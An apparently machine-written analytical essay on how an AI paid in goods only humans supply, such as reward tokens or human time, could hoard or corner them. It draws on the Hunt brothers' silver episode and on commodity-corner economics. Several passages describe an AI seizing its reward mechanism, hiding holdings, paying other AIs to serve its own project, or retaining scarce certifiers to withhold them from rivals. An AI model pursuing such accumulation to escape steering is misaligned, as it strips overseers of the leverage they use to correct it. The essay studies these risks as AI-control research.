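# Cornering the supply of human-only goods by an accumulating AI

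## What it would mean for an AI to corner goods that only humans supply

Steering by exchange is a proposed way of keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) responsive to human wishes. Humans give the AI a lasting desire for some good that it cannot produce, then supply that good in return for doing what they ask. If people want cheaper solar cells this year and a vaccine next year, they change which work they reward, and the AI's desire stays the same. Most alignment research instead aims to build an AI that shares human goals from the start. That approach can fail if designers specify the goals badly or if the goals later shift.

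A human-only good is something an AI wants that, by design or by nature, only humans can supply. Humans can influence what the AI does by offering or withholding the good, but this bargaining power depends on scarcity. An AI that already holds a great deal of the good, or controls the people who produce it, has less reason to respond to the next offer. It could reach that position lawfully, by earning, saving and buying. Commodity traders have long called the extreme case a corner, and the best-known modern example is the Hunt brothers' attempt on the silver market in 1979 and 1980.

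### Paying an AI in something it cannot make

The clearest early version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined ways of controlling a machine far more capable than people. Bostrom, who credited the idea to Carl Shulman, imagined an AI that wants to receive a stream of "cryptographic reward tokens" for their own sake. Each token is a sequence of numbers that is the key to a cipher. The developers generate the keys before creating the AI and build the ciphers into its motivation system, so that only a genuine key satisfies the AI. They store the keys in a secure place where they can quickly destroy them if the AI tries to seize them. As long as the AI cooperates, they hand the keys over at a steady rate.

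Suppose the AI always believes that defecting carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token, while cooperating keeps that risk below 1 per cent. Bostrom argued that an AI which maximises its expected reward would then always cooperate, provided that later tokens count for much less than the next one. He also wanted to rule out wireheading, in which an AI tampers with its own reward signal. An AI that wants the token itself would gain nothing by rewiring itself to believe that it had received one.

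Bostrom had doubts about the scheme. Humans would have to be able to tell whether the AI's work served their interests. The AI might also not trust them to reward it, since the operator could change their mind, raise the standard, overlook good work or become incapacitated. Bostrom treated this distrust as a reason for the AI to seize the reward mechanism, but it is arguably just as good a reason to save. The AI could build up a reserve while rewards still arrive, which is far less risky than seizing the mechanism. Bostrom's discussion of the tokens does not cover this possibility.

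Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a more recent version in *Reward button alignment*. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a reward signal strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. The developers connect the reward to a physical button and press it a few times where the AI can see, and the AI comes to want more presses. They can then promise a press in return for almost any task. In one of his examples, a person gives the AI $100,000 of seed capital and promises a press if it turns the money into $1 billion, with a year's delay so that lawyers and accountants can look for wrongdoing. Byrnes thinks Bostrom's passage is dated, because developers cannot simply give an AI a final goal, but that reward training could make the core of the token idea workable. He still calls the overall plan terrible, because a capable enough AI would try to take the button.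 He thinks tokens would be only marginally better, even if several keyholders had to agree to each release.

There is little evidence that present AI systems respond to payment. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* suggests a workable test, which is that an AI wants something if acquiring it would meaningfully change its behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic ran roughly this test on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus. They let the model object to tasks it disliked, in some cases offering a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to raise its objection directly with Fish. This may hint that a hearing from a person is a human-only good that AIs could want, though the model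 may only have used whatever channel for objecting it had.

### Three kinds of human-only good

Some human-only goods are scarce because humans make them so. A reward token is a countable unit of reward that humans issue and an AI cannot make for itself. The issuer is the person or body that creates the tokens and sets the rules for holding them, and those rules determine whether an AI can store or resell them. A bare key of Bostrom's kind is easy to keep, but his AI values *receiving* it, so keys it already has are worth nothing further to it. A useful hoard requires tokens that the AI accepts now and redeems later. Resale is harder because a key is a number, so a seller who passes it on still knows it, and a key that fits one AI's motivation system may be worthless to another. An issuer who wants tokens to change hands would have to keep a register of holders, while an issuer who does not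 could assign each token to a named AI and refuse to honour it from anyone else. Presses of Byrnes's button cannot be stored at all, so an AI could at most collect promises of future presses.

Human time and judgement are scarce by nature. A reviewer's verdict, a witness's word and an hour of a teacher's attention are goods that only humans can supply, provided that the AI wants them from a person and would not accept a machine's imitation. Human buyers already have such preferences. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, uses "relational sector" for the part of the economy in which human involvement is part of a good's value. An hour of attention cannot be stored, but an AI can hold a claim on future hours, such as an employment contract, a retainer or an exclusive option, and resell it if the contract allows. This makes human time easier to corner than it first looks, since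 the buyer needs only contracts and no storage space.

The remaining kind consists of products made from tokens or from human time: recorded judgements, signed certificates, collections of human ratings, and handmade objects. Most of these are easy to store and sell, but some become outdated. A file of ratings from 2026 records what people thought in 2026, so an AI will need newer ratings if it wants to know or satisfy current human opinion, but not if it merely wants objects with a human origin.

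Money belongs to none of these kinds, although much of the current discussion of paying AIs concerns it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes rewarding a misaligned AI for cooperating with a donation to a foundation, earmarked for that AI's interests. Most of the donation would be invested until humans can judge whether the AI kept its word. The fund stores value and is designed to grow, but an AI can earn money from anyone, including other AIs, so humans are not the only suppliers.

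### Hoarding, corners and monopsony

Hoarding means holding more of a good than one currently uses. A corner is control of enough of a good's available supply to dictate terms to those who need it. Monopsony is market power held by a buyer, which lets it push down the price it pays. The three often occur together but need not. A lone AI that saves up tokens is hoarding, and may well become harder to steer, but it has no corner because nobody needs to get tokens from it. The philosopher John Danaher, in a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), observed that the tokens would be more or less meaningless to human beings. A corner in tokens would therefore affect other AIs that want them, and humans only through those AIs. People do need one another's time, so an AI that had hired most of a country's judges would have a corner that affected its citizens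 immediately.

Cornering also differs from forgery, theft and manipulation, the failures that Bostrom and Byrnes chiefly worry about. Forgery means producing a valid token without the issuer. Bostrom warned that it would be hard to devise a cipher that a superintelligent code-breaker couldn't break, because traces of the random numbers might survive in the generating device or even in an observer's brain. Theft means raiding the vault or seizing the button. Manipulation means deceiving, threatening or, in Byrnes's word, brainwashing the people who decide. An AI that corners a good instead does the work, takes the wage and buys more from willing sellers, so an auditor who checked every token for authenticity and every payment for fraud might find nothing wrong. The distinction is less clear if the AI lies about how much it holds or hides its holdings behind other owners.

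Human time is harder to steal than to buy. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, points out that ants could do work worth paying for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, and that people could get almost none of it by force. In the model in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a dominant AI takes some but not all of what trapped humans make, because they can respond to heavier taking by producing only enough to live on. They are protected because they control what they have yet to produce, and a worker who agrees to a long exclusive contract gives up part of that control.

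### Why an AI might accumulate

An accumulating AI could be trying to stop needing humans, pay them less, become the paymaster of other AIs, or withhold the good from others. How much of the good it needs and whom it harms depend on its purpose.

An AI can make itself less dependent on humans by saving the tokens it exchanges for goods only they supply. Suppose it earns thirty tokens a month and redeems ten. After two years it holds 480, enough to let it turn down any task it dislikes for the next four years. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses the analogy of a hungry dog, which obeys a trainer who controls the food but is much less inclined to obey if it has found a spilled stash. How much leverage humans lose depends on how much the AI still gains from their cooperation, which Mohseni (2026) includes in a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism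 Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In that model, the AI keeps a fraction θ of its productivity if humans contribute nothing. An AI that cares nothing for humans and has no retaliation to fear will then give up at most a share 1 − θ of all resources to keep them working, so at θ = 0.7 humans can get no more than 30 per cent. Mohseni has in mind AIs that become independent as they become more capable. A stockpile would have a similar effect without any gain in capability, but only until it ran out.

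Money paid to an AI may also never return to the buyer. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) contains a small model with two humans, one AI and a single unit of wealth. One human gets a reward of 100 from buying the AI's services and only 5 from buying the other human's. But the AI then spends the unit on itself, whereas the other human spends it back with the buyer, so buying from the human yields 5 every second period. With a discount factor γ (the weight on a reward one period later), that stream is worth 5/(1 − γ²), which exceeds 100 once γ is above roughly 0.975. A buyer that patient does better to avoid the AI.

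An AI that intends to keep using humans may accumulate in order to pay them less. For example, it could buy most of the expert reviews in some field and build up a year's supply. If it then stopped buying for six months, reviewers with no other large customer would accept a lower fee. Mohseni's results suggest that competition among AIs for human partners raises the human share, up to the limit of 1 − θ, so humans lose when one buyer displaces the rest. They also suggest that if the AI can get the same input from any of several identical groups of people, each group receives only what it would have had with no agreement, however badly the AI needs the input. Humans do better where a single body controls the supply, as the issuer of a reward token necessarily does. Reviewers are numerous and would have to organise to gain that control.

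An AI would attack the issuer's advantage by becoming a paymaster itself. Suppose a hundred AIs want the same transferable token, and one of them saves several thousand. It can now offer the others double the human rate to work on its own project, and they will put that work ahead of human requests. The human issuer still controls every new token but is no longer the only source of tokens, so the AI can use the tokens, which humans designed for steering AIs, to steer other AIs for its own purposes. This cannot happen if tokens are worthless to any AI but the first recipient.

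Withholding is the purpose closest to a classic corner. Suppose a regulator accepts safety certificates only from about three hundred qualified people. An AI could keep a rival AI's or a human firm's product off the market by retaining all of them for the next two years and giving them little to do. It need not have any use for the certificates itself. Of the four purposes, only withholding requires control of nearly the whole supply, because a few unretained certifiers would be enough to defeat it.

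An AI might also end up in any of these positions without aiming to. A cautious system that saved because it didn't trust whoever paid it would weaken human bargaining power as much as a scheming system with the same savings. Theorists have long expected acquiring resources to be useful for almost any goal.

### What has been written on the question

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published work on an AI cornering the rewards that humans supply. In the nearest recent study, from November 2026, Mohseni examines when exchange protects humans but does not discuss stockpiling. The literature on making deals with AIs has focused on whether a deal is possible at all. Redwood Research sees the central bottleneck as the difficulty of making promises that an AI can believe. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds two more barriers: the gains from trade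 may be small, and the AI may be a risky counterparty for humans. There has been little attention to what happens after many successful deals, when the AI has been well paid for years.

The relevant evidence has to come from neighbouring subjects. Commodity markets offer well-documented corners and the rules that exchanges and governments wrote in response. Labour economics and competition law cover dominant buyers, monetary history covers currencies that lose value when people hold them, and a young experimental literature covers how AI agents trade. None of this work addresses an AI's wages. Silver is the natural place to begin because the Hunts built much of their position openly, and exchange officials still took months to decide how to respond.

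## How a corner works, and how the Hunt brothers' silver position failed

A futures contract is a standard agreement to buy or sell a fixed quantity of a good in a later month at a price set today. Traders call the buyer the long and the seller the short. The long gains if the price rises, and the short gains if it falls. One silver contract on the Commodity Exchange in New York (Comex) covers 5,000 ounces. Most traders never handle any silver, because they can leave the market by making the opposite trade. For example, a long who bought at $9 an ounce can sell a matching contract at $10 and keep the difference. Only contracts still open at the end require delivery, which the short makes at a warehouse licensed by the exchange.

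Both sides put down a deposit, called margin, which is small compared with the value of the contract. After each day's trading, the side that lost money pays the loss in cash. If a trader can't pay, the broker has to cover the loss and will normally sell the position.

Every contract has a long and a short, but the amount of silver in the warehouses doesn't limit the number of contracts, so longs can hold claims on several times what is there. This does no harm as long as most of them sell their contracts before the delivery month ends. A corner becomes possible when one long holds a large share of the claims and will sell only at its own price.

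### How a large long squeezes the shorts

A short with an expiring contract can deliver the good or buy the contract back, and will do whichever is cheaper. *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) bases its explanation of corners on this choice. If the last unit costs $55 to deliver, every short still in the market will pay up to $55 to get out of a contract, but no more.

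A large long can push this figure up by demanding more of the good than the delivery point has in stock. The shorts then have to fetch supplies from further away and outbid the people who would otherwise have used them, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. For grain, the main expense is transport. Silver is cheap to ship for its value, but Pirrong notes that a corner in silver succeeded in 1998 because London could test the purity of only so much metal in a short time. A corner therefore depends on deliverable supply, the amount that sellers can bring to market in time at close to the normal price, which may be a small fraction of the amount that exists.

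The long then loses money on the goods it has accumulated. It has taken delivery of a large quantity that it doesn't need, in a place that now has too much. Once it stops buying, the local price drops below what it would have been without the corner, and the long has to sell at that price. Traders call this "burying the corpse". A corner makes money only if the long gains more from the shorts who buy their way out than it loses on these sales.

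Suppose, for example, that delivering the q-th unit costs q dollars, and buyers at the delivery point will pay 100 − q dollars a unit when q units are on sale. In a competitive market, 50 units are sold at $50 each. One trader has bought 120 contracts at $50, for $6,000 in all, and now decides how many units to take delivery of. The trader settles the other contracts at the marginal cost of delivery, then sells the delivered units.

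| Units taken | Contracts settled | Settlement price | Cash from settling | Resale price | Cash from resale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | $50 | $3,500 | $50 | $2,500 | $6,000 |
| 55 | 65 | $55 | $3,575 | $45 | $2,475 | $6,050 |
| 60 | 60 | $60 | $3,600 | $40 | $2,400 | $6,000 |
| 65 | 55 | $65 | $3,575 | $35 | $2,275 | $5,850 |

The long does best by taking 55 units, five more than it would in a competitive market, and it earns only $50. If it holds out for $65, it is cheaper for the shorts to deliver 65 units, and the long loses $150. Pirrong describes the same mistake in real corners. Joseph Leiter, in Chicago wheat in 1898, and BP, in propane in 2004, both asked for a price that drew in far more of the good than they expected.

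If the long holds N contracts and takes Q units, its total is (N − Q)Q + Q(100 − Q). This is largest at Q = (N + 100)/4, where the profit from cornering is (N − 100)²/8. A long with 100 contracts or fewer gains nothing. Each extra unit delivered raises the settlement price by a dollar and lowers the resale price by the same amount, so the contracts the long settles must outnumber the units it takes. Above 100 contracts the profit grows quickly, and a long with 250, five times the competitive supply, would make about $2,800.

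Some traders have found ways to limit their losses on the goods they are left with after a corner. Pirrong mentions nineteenth-century Chicago dealers in pork ribs who cut up the ribs they received so that nobody could deliver them against futures again. A trader with a long position can also sell the goods in advance at a fixed price, or keep them off the market to help corner the next month's contract.

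A corner depends on stealth, because shorts who saw it coming would demand a price that made it unprofitable. In the example, they would refuse to sell for less than $55, so the long would pay $6,600 for a position that returns $6,050. Pirrong argues that a corner is easiest to hide in a busy market, where one trader's orders are hard to notice. The most vulnerable contract is one that is traded worldwide but can be delivered only in one small place. Once the shorts are caught, they have trouble getting out early. Each exit weakens the long's hold on the rest, so small shorts all prefer to let somebody else go first. A single large short can do better by negotiating a private settlement.

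### What corners did to prices

Pirrong's earlier research documented 124 corners and squeezes in the United States between 1867 and 1921, or more than two a year. Some of them reversed the usual flow of trade. During the cotton corners of 1903 and 1909–10, English spinners shipped cotton back to the United States for delivery, and it returned to England as soon as each corner ended.

Corners in shares work in much the same way, because short sellers sell borrowed shares that they must eventually return. Allen, Litov and Mei (2004), in *Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage*, collected old newspaper prices for thirteen corners between 1863 and 1928, most of them in railway shares, and added the silver episode of 1980. The average daily return was 0.4 per cent before the corners, rose to 3.3 per cent in the last days before the corner was complete, and fell to −2.9 per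 cent in the ten days after. Daily volatility more than doubled, from 2.9 to 6.6 per cent. Trading could then almost stop, as it did in Northern Pacific railway shares in 1901, when average volume fell from about 119,000 shares a day to 980. Pirrong's account predicts this rise and collapse, although the sample comes from a chronicle of Wall Street history and so leans towards famous cases.

Allen and colleagues count ten of the fourteen corners as successes. The other four failed because large amounts of new supply reached the market in time or because the government stepped in. Allen and colleagues also describe Daniel Drew, a director of the Erie Railroad who had sold its shares short and covered his position by having the railroad issue new ones. A buyer cannot corner short sellers who can create the good they owe, and the issuer of a reward token can create more tokens unless its own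 rules forbid it.

### A buyer who might really want the good

American courts and regulators have often assumed that a long has no market power if its position is smaller than the deliverable supply. Pirrong (2019), in *Sheep in Wolves' Clothing*, shows that this holds only if everyone expects the long to resell what it receives. In that case a short can deliver from existing stocks without pushing up the price, because the same goods will soon be back on sale. If the long will consume the good, each delivery leaves less for everyone else, so the cost of delivery rises from the first unit. The long then has market power even if the warehouses hold much more than it could demand.

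A trader with no use for the good can exploit this by behaving like one who has. Suppose the normal price is $50, and that a real user would value the good at $60 a unit. Delivering to a reseller costs the shorts $50 a unit, while delivering Q units to a real user costs them 50 + Q dollars at the margin. They can't tell which kind of long they face and think the chances are even. In Pirrong's model they keep delivering until the expected marginal cost equals the price that the long is asking:

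0.5 × (50 + Q) + 0.5 × 50 = 60

In this case, the shorts deliver 20 units. A bluffer with 60 contracts settles the other 40 at $60 and resells its 20 units at, say, $48 after expenses. It makes $3,360, against $3,000 for selling all 60 contracts at the normal price. The bluff works even if the warehouses hold 100 units. If the shorts see a one-in-four chance that the bluffer is a real user, they deliver 40 units and its gain shrinks from $360 to $120, so the bluffer has an incentive to look like a real user.

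People argued over a similar issue in the soybean market in 1989. The Italian agricultural company Ferruzzi built up a position in July futures that, by Pirrong's figures, was five times the deliverable supply in Chicago. Its purchases made up less than 1 per cent of trading in the contract. Ferruzzi said it needed the beans for its own processing and export business. The Chicago Board of Trade did not accept this and ordered large holders to cut their positions.

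Pirrong's evidence comes from prices and shipments, so it doesn't depend on what Ferruzzi's managers intended. Soybean prices were generally falling, but the price of the expiring Chicago contract rose relative to later contracts and to prices elsewhere. The Chicago price had been equal to the New Orleans price, but it fell to 50 cents a bushel below it when the July contract ended. Barges carried soybeans up the Illinois River to Chicago while elevators in the city were loading soybeans to ship down it. This traffic would be hard to explain without a distorted price.

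Ferruzzi could still have been telling the truth about needing soybeans. Pirrong points out that a company may be a real consumer of a good but have its factories elsewhere, which makes delivery in Chicago an expensive way to get it. Such a company can squeeze the shorts and also use the beans, so regulators can't rule out a squeeze just because a large holder has a real use for the good.

### How the Hunts built their position

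Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, sons of the Texas oil magnate H. L. Hunt, began buying silver in the early 1970s, when it cost about $2 an ounce and they thought it far too cheap. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission later reconstructed their trading in *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982). By 1974 the family had about 50 million ounces. The price climbed to $6.70, then fell back when Mexico sold 55 million ounces. That sale might have warned them how much silver a high price can bring onto the market.

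Between the end of July 1979 and 1 January 1980, the Hunts and International Metals Investment Company (IMIC), a Bermuda company they ran with two Saudi investors, increased their silver position from about 123 million ounces to 195 million. Roughly half of this was in futures and the rest mostly in metal. Over the same months the price rose from about $9 an ounce to about $35, and on 17 January it briefly passed $50. At that price their silver was worth more than $9.8 billion on paper.

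How dominant this made the Hunts depends on which stock of silver their holding is compared with. The SEC staff put it at about 15 per cent of estimated world stocks. But Berkovitz (2010), testifying as general counsel of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in *Speculative Position Limits and Metals*, said that the Hunts and another set of buyers, the Conti Group, together owned more than half of the deliverable silver in Comex's licensed depositories at the end of December 1979. Their contracts for March delivery came to a further 122 per cent of all the silver in licensed depositories.

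According to the chronology in Portland State University's *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, Comex's silver committee interviewed Herbert Hunt on 6 November. He denied working with the Conti Group and said he had no physical silver and did not intend to take delivery. Three weeks later Bunker bought 250 December contracts just before their delivery date, and the SEC staff found that he took delivery on 400 December contracts at a single broker. Bunker seems to have wanted the metal itself. Financial Advisor's *Hunt's Death Revives Memory of Billions Lost on Silver Wager* recounts that he chartered three Boeing 707s to fly silver to Switzerland, with a dozen sharpshooting cowboys as guards.

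The rising price helped to pay for all this, so the arrangement worked as long as silver kept going up. At the turn of the year the Hunts and IMIC held futures on about 97 million ounces, so each $1 rise in the price per ounce brought them about $97 million in cash from the losing side. They withdrew the money as it came in. At the time, a $30,000 deposit controlled a contract worth more than $170,000. They also borrowed against their bullion, and owed $522 million on silver loans by 17 January.

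### How the position failed

On 7 January 1980, Comex capped the size of silver futures positions under an emergency measure that the Portland State chronology calls Silver Rule 7. By Berkovitz's account, the limits were 500 contracts for the nearest delivery month and 2,000 for all months together. Popular accounts often mistakenly describe the rule as a restriction on buying with borrowed money. The exchange complained that a few buyers were apparently using futures as a "vehicle to acquire silver bullion", so it was objecting to buyers who wanted the metal itself.

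The price went on rising for another ten days. On 21 January Comex limited silver futures to liquidation only, which meant that traders could close old positions but only genuine hedgers could open new ones. The Chicago Board of Trade brought in a similar rule the next morning. Silver fell by about $10 that day, to $34. The Hunts could no longer support the price by buying more futures, and neither could anyone who might have joined them.

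Supply and demand were also pushing the price of silver down. The SEC staff found that industrial demand was falling quickly and that high prices had drawn out new supplies. People melted down coins and cutlery, and according to the Silver Institute, recycled silver rose from 152 million ounces in 1978 to 302 million in 1980. The price might well have fallen without any new exchange rule, though probably not by $10 in a day.

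The Hunts also complained that some of the exchange's governors, or their employers, were short of silver and stood to gain from the rules. The CFTC looked into this and said in 1982 that it had found no evidence that would prove a conflict of interest, though the people who changed the rules did belong to the trade the Hunts were squeezing.

The Hunts took on one of their largest commitments in a deal with Philipp Brothers, a metals dealer that wanted to get out of its short position. The dealer owned a lot of silver and had sold about 12,000 futures contracts to protect itself against a fall in the price. As silver rose, it had to pay cash every day on those contracts, and it feared the total might reach $3 billion. The Hunts were the only holders of long contracts big enough to release it. In mid-January they agreed to buy 28.5 million ounces for about $1.04 billion and handed over 5,698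 of their futures contracts, which cancelled nearly half of the dealer's short position. The agreed price was about $36 an ounce, in a week when silver closed between $38.75 and $48.70.

This looks much like the private settlement that Pirrong expects between a cornerer and a large short, with the discount as the price of getting out. The deal soon hurt the Hunts, because they had taken more silver where a classic cornerer would have taken cash, and they now owed $434 million, due on 31 March.

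From late January the Hunts had to make daily payments as the price fell, instead of receiving them. They also had to pay for the metal on contracts that they allowed to mature. Their silver borrowing rose to about $1.4 billion, and lenders began to refuse them. The Hunts had no plans to sell their silver, but their bankers had to consider what a sale would do to the price. Barclays turned down a request for $100 million on 4 March, partly because the loan would need so much silver as security that selling it after a default might push the price too low to recover the money.

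The SEC staff's records show that the trouble began two weeks before the 27 March margin call that most retellings treat as the moment of collapse. On 13 March IMIC told the broker Merrill Lynch that it couldn't pay a call of about $45 million on time, and on 17 March the Hunts told another broker, Bache, that they had no cash for a call of $44 million. Both brokers accepted silver instead of money. Payments to the remaining brokers stopped on 25 and 26 March. Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, first heard of a serious danger to the financial system when a brokerage house called him urgently at midday on the 26th. Time's *He Has a Passion for Silver* reported that Bache announced a $100 million call on the 27th, which the Hunts could not or would not meet. Financial Advisor puts the figure at $134 million.

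On 27 March the brokers sold. Bache asked Comex to keep the silver market shut that morning, then asked the CFTC, and both refused. Silver fell to $10.80. By the next evening, five of the six large stockbroking firms SEC staff examined had sold nearly all of the Hunts' futures. SEC staff found that Merrill Lynch sold more slowly, partly because selling everything at once would not have covered what the account owed.

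The family's silver debts were about $1.75 billion, not counting margin calls. To settle with Engelhard, the parent of Philipp Brothers, the Hunts gave up 8.5 million ounces of silver they had put up as security and a share of their Arctic oil licences. Banks lent $1.1 billion to Placid Oil, which the family's trusts owned, and Placid paid off the remaining debts. The Hunts still held a great deal of silver, but it was now security for a loan.

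### Whether it was a corner

In 1985 the CFTC formally accused the Hunts of manipulating the market, but a private lawsuit by Minpeco reached a jury first. Minpeco, the Peruvian state company that marketed the country's minerals, had held short positions in silver and lost heavily as the price rose. In August 1988 a federal jury in New York found that Bunker, Herbert and their brother Lamar, who had traded on a smaller scale, had broken commodities and antitrust law and committed fraud. It also found Bunker and Herbert liable for racketeering. According to Time's *Big Bill for a Bullion Binge*, the jury set the damages at $63 million, the damages were tripled under antitrust law, and earlier settlements with Minpeco reduced the total to $134 million.

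In *Minpeco, S.A. v. Hunt*, Judge Morris Lasker in 1989 refused the defendants' request for a new trial or a judgment in their favour. Much depended on the jury's definition of the market, which covered three expiring futures contracts and the silver in the exchanges' warehouses that sellers could deliver on them. Minpeco's economist left out equally pure silver elsewhere because he understood that making it deliverable took a few weeks. The defence offered testimony that it took very little time. If the defence was right, the shorts had far more silver available to deliver and the Hunts had far less power over them. Lasker ruled that the jury was entitled to decide whom to believe.

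Several experts think "corner" is the wrong word. Jeffrey Christian, a silver analyst, told Financial Advisor that the Hunts never tried to corner silver and had simply invested "in a big way, a sloppy way". Pirrong at least doubts that it was only a classic corner. The economist Jeffrey Williams, who testified for the defence, wrote a book questioning the case against them. Reviewing the book in *Manipulation on Trial*, Webb (1996) suggested that a jury of economists who believe in efficient markets might have disagreed with the real one.

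The Los Angeles Times' *Hunts Deny Manipulating Silver Prices* reported that the Hunts' lawyers blamed silver's rise on the Soviet move into Afghanistan, the fall of the shah of Iran, higher oil prices and double-digit interest rates. These events must explain part of the rise, since gold also roughly tripled between the summer of 1979 and January 1980. But silver rose more than fivefold over the same period.

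The more convincing objection is that a cornerer makes money by selling contracts to trapped shorts at the top, whereas the Hunts mostly held on, took delivery and kept buying. Allen and colleagues class silver as a failed corner and found no late spike in its price. By the day of the liquidation-only rule, silver had gained only about 6 per cent more than they would have expected, compared with 53 per cent for successful corners. However, they based the expected gain on the previous months, when silver was already rising very fast.

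The Hunts look like hoarders whose position was large enough to act as a corner on the people who owed them silver. Philipp Brothers had to bargain with the Hunts whether or not they had planned a corner. The Hunts never controlled most of the world's silver, and they didn't need to, because the shorts could deliver only silver that was in the right place and form by the right date. Afterward, the CFTC required exchanges to set position limits for every commodity that the CFTC did not already limit itself.

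### What carries over to an accumulating AI

An AI that wants a human-only good for itself does not have to resell its units into a falling market. Suppose that the long in the earlier example keeps its deliveries and values each unit at $50. It then does best by taking 85 units and settling its other 35 contracts at $85 each, which leaves it with cash and goods worth $7,225. A trader who has to resell can make no more than $6,050. The long that keeps its units would also gain from squeezing with any position above 50 contracts, while the reseller needs more than 100. In Pirrong's account, losses on resale are the main natural check on corners, and they would not restrain this kind of buyer.

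Such an AI would not need to bluff either. Pirrong's false customer has power because it might be a real one. If designers give an AI a lasting desire for a good, everyone who trades with it knows that whatever it takes may never come back on the market. In a market with futures or other promises of delivery, this knowledge alone could give the AI some power over the price even while it holds less than the deliverable supply.

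Debt is another weakness that an accumulating AI might not share. The Hunts lost control because they had to find cash every day as the price fell. If they had owned only bullion and owed nothing, they would have been much poorer at the end of March, but they could have kept all their silver. If an AI has earned its reward tokens by working, no lender can force it to sell them, and it doesn't have to find cash when they lose value. Its hold on human time is less secure. An AI that retains three hundred safety certifiers has to pay them every month, and if its income stops, it will lose control of their time much as the Hunts lost control of their silver.

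Such an AI would usually have no short sellers to squeeze. The classic squeeze needs people who have promised to deliver something by a fixed date and can get it only at the price set by whoever cornered the supply. Hoarding tokens puts nobody in that position, and neither do most corners in human time. A firm that needs a certificate may have to pay whatever the AI asks, but that is an ordinary monopoly, and the firm can at least wait or do without.

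Humans could create the missing shorts themselves by promising rewards in advance. Promising an AI ten thousand digital tokens by December gives it no extra power if the issuer can create them at no cost. But suppose the issuer promises ten thousand signed reviews, each requiring an hour of a qualified person's attention, and the AI then hires most of the reviewers. The issuer must now outbid the AI for their time or pay the AI to cancel the promise. The AI would hold both the claims and the means of meeting them, as a cornerer in Chicago did, and it could have acquired both openly. An issuer can avoid this squeeze by never committing to deliver scarce human work by a fixed date.

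## How a stockpile of rewards weakens human bargaining power

An AI can't easily create a shortage of reward tokens if the issuer can make more at will, but new tokens give the issuer little bargaining power if the AI no longer cares about getting them. A stockpile can make the AI stop caring even if it is a tiny part of the supply and nobody else wants the tokens. Human bargaining power over an AI with savings depends on, and can conveniently be measured by, how much the AI values the next payment. How long the AI's stockpile would last if payment stopped also matters.

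### What one more token is worth

Suppose an AI holding S tokens gets utility, or satisfaction, of ln(1 + S), where ln is the natural logarithm. Economists often use this curve for a want that weakens as a person gets more but never disappears. One more token raises the AI's utility by ln(2 + S) − ln(1 + S), which is 0.69 when it holds 0 tokens, 0.095 when it holds 9 and 0.010 when it holds 99. If doing a task lowers the AI's utility by 0.05 through effort and lost opportunities, the AI will do it for one token when it holds 0 or 9 tokens, but not when it holds 99.

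Humans could offer more, but to make up for a cost of c units to an AI holding S tokens, they have to pay at least (1 + S)(eᶜ − 1) tokens, so the price of a task rises in proportion to 1 + S. If a task costs the AI ln 2 units, or about 0.69, an AI with no tokens will do it for one token, but an AI with 9 requires 10 and an AI with 99 requires 100. If the AI saves everything it earns, each payment doubles the price of the next such task. Starting from nothing, the price reaches 512 tokens for the tenth task and more than half a million for the twentieth.

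An issuer who creates tokens for free could keep offering rewards this large for some time, but nobody could offer that much in hours of human attention. Even free tokens would add to the stockpile that made the AI hard to influence.

### How long the stock lasts

The logarithmic curve describes an AI that values holding tokens. An AI might instead spend them, for example on conversations with people or expert reviews. If it has 1,000 tokens and uses 10 a month, it can go without earning more for 100 months, or over eight years. If it halves its use, or still earns 5 a month from someone, the stock lasts 200 months.

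If an AI has a stock of rewards that will last 100 months, a threat to stop paying it takes effect only when the stock runs out. If each month of delay multiplies the value it places on a reward by γ, a permanent stoppage matters to it only γ¹⁰⁰ times as much as it would to an AI with no savings. That is 37 per cent as much at γ = 0.99, but only 0.6 per cent at γ = 0.95. Bostrom's token scheme relies on the AI being impatient, which makes it easy to control when it has no savings but almost indifferent to the threat when it has large ones. An impatient AI has little reason to save, but it could still end up with a large stock if humans paid it faster than it could use its rewards.

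Humans, too, can hold out for only so long. Suppose an AI schedules operations for a group of hospitals, and replacing it would take six months. If it uses 10 tokens a month, it needs only 60 to outlast the hospitals. A stock that looks harmless compared with the total supply may therefore be enough to win a dispute, and the amount needed depends on how quickly humans can find a substitute.

An AI can place little value on the next token and still be vulnerable if humans stop supplying them. If it has 99 tokens and uses 50 a month, one more token today would barely matter to it, but without new supply it would run out in about two months. A pure collector never uses its tokens, so a stoppage wouldn't shrink its stock, but humans can keep steering it if it always wants another.

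### Wants that can be satisfied and wants that cannot

Designers who could choose the AI's wants would face a dilemma. If a want is easy to satisfy, the AI has little reason to corner the supply, but it soon stops needing the rewards people offer. If the want has no limit, the AI responds to every offer but also gains the most from controlling the supply.

Suppose three AIs value tokens differently. The first has linear utility, so each token adds one unit however many it already has. The second has logarithmic utility, and the third wants only 100 tokens. Each can earn 1,000 tokens by cooperating, or risk everything on a bid to control a million. The bid might consist of buying long contracts with most of the people who produce the rewards. If it fails, the AI ends up with nothing.

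The linear AI will bid if its chance of success is above 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1 per cent. The logarithmic AI compares ln(1,001), or 6.9, with a chance of ln(1,000,001), or 13.8, so it needs slightly better than even odds. The last AI gets everything it wants by cooperating, so it has no reason to take any risk.

| The AI's wants | Value of the next token at a stock of 99 | At a stock of 999 | Chance of success needed for a bid |
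|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0.1 per cent |
| Logarithmic | 0.010 | 0.001 | Just over 50 per cent |
| 100 tokens only | 1 | 0 | Never bids |

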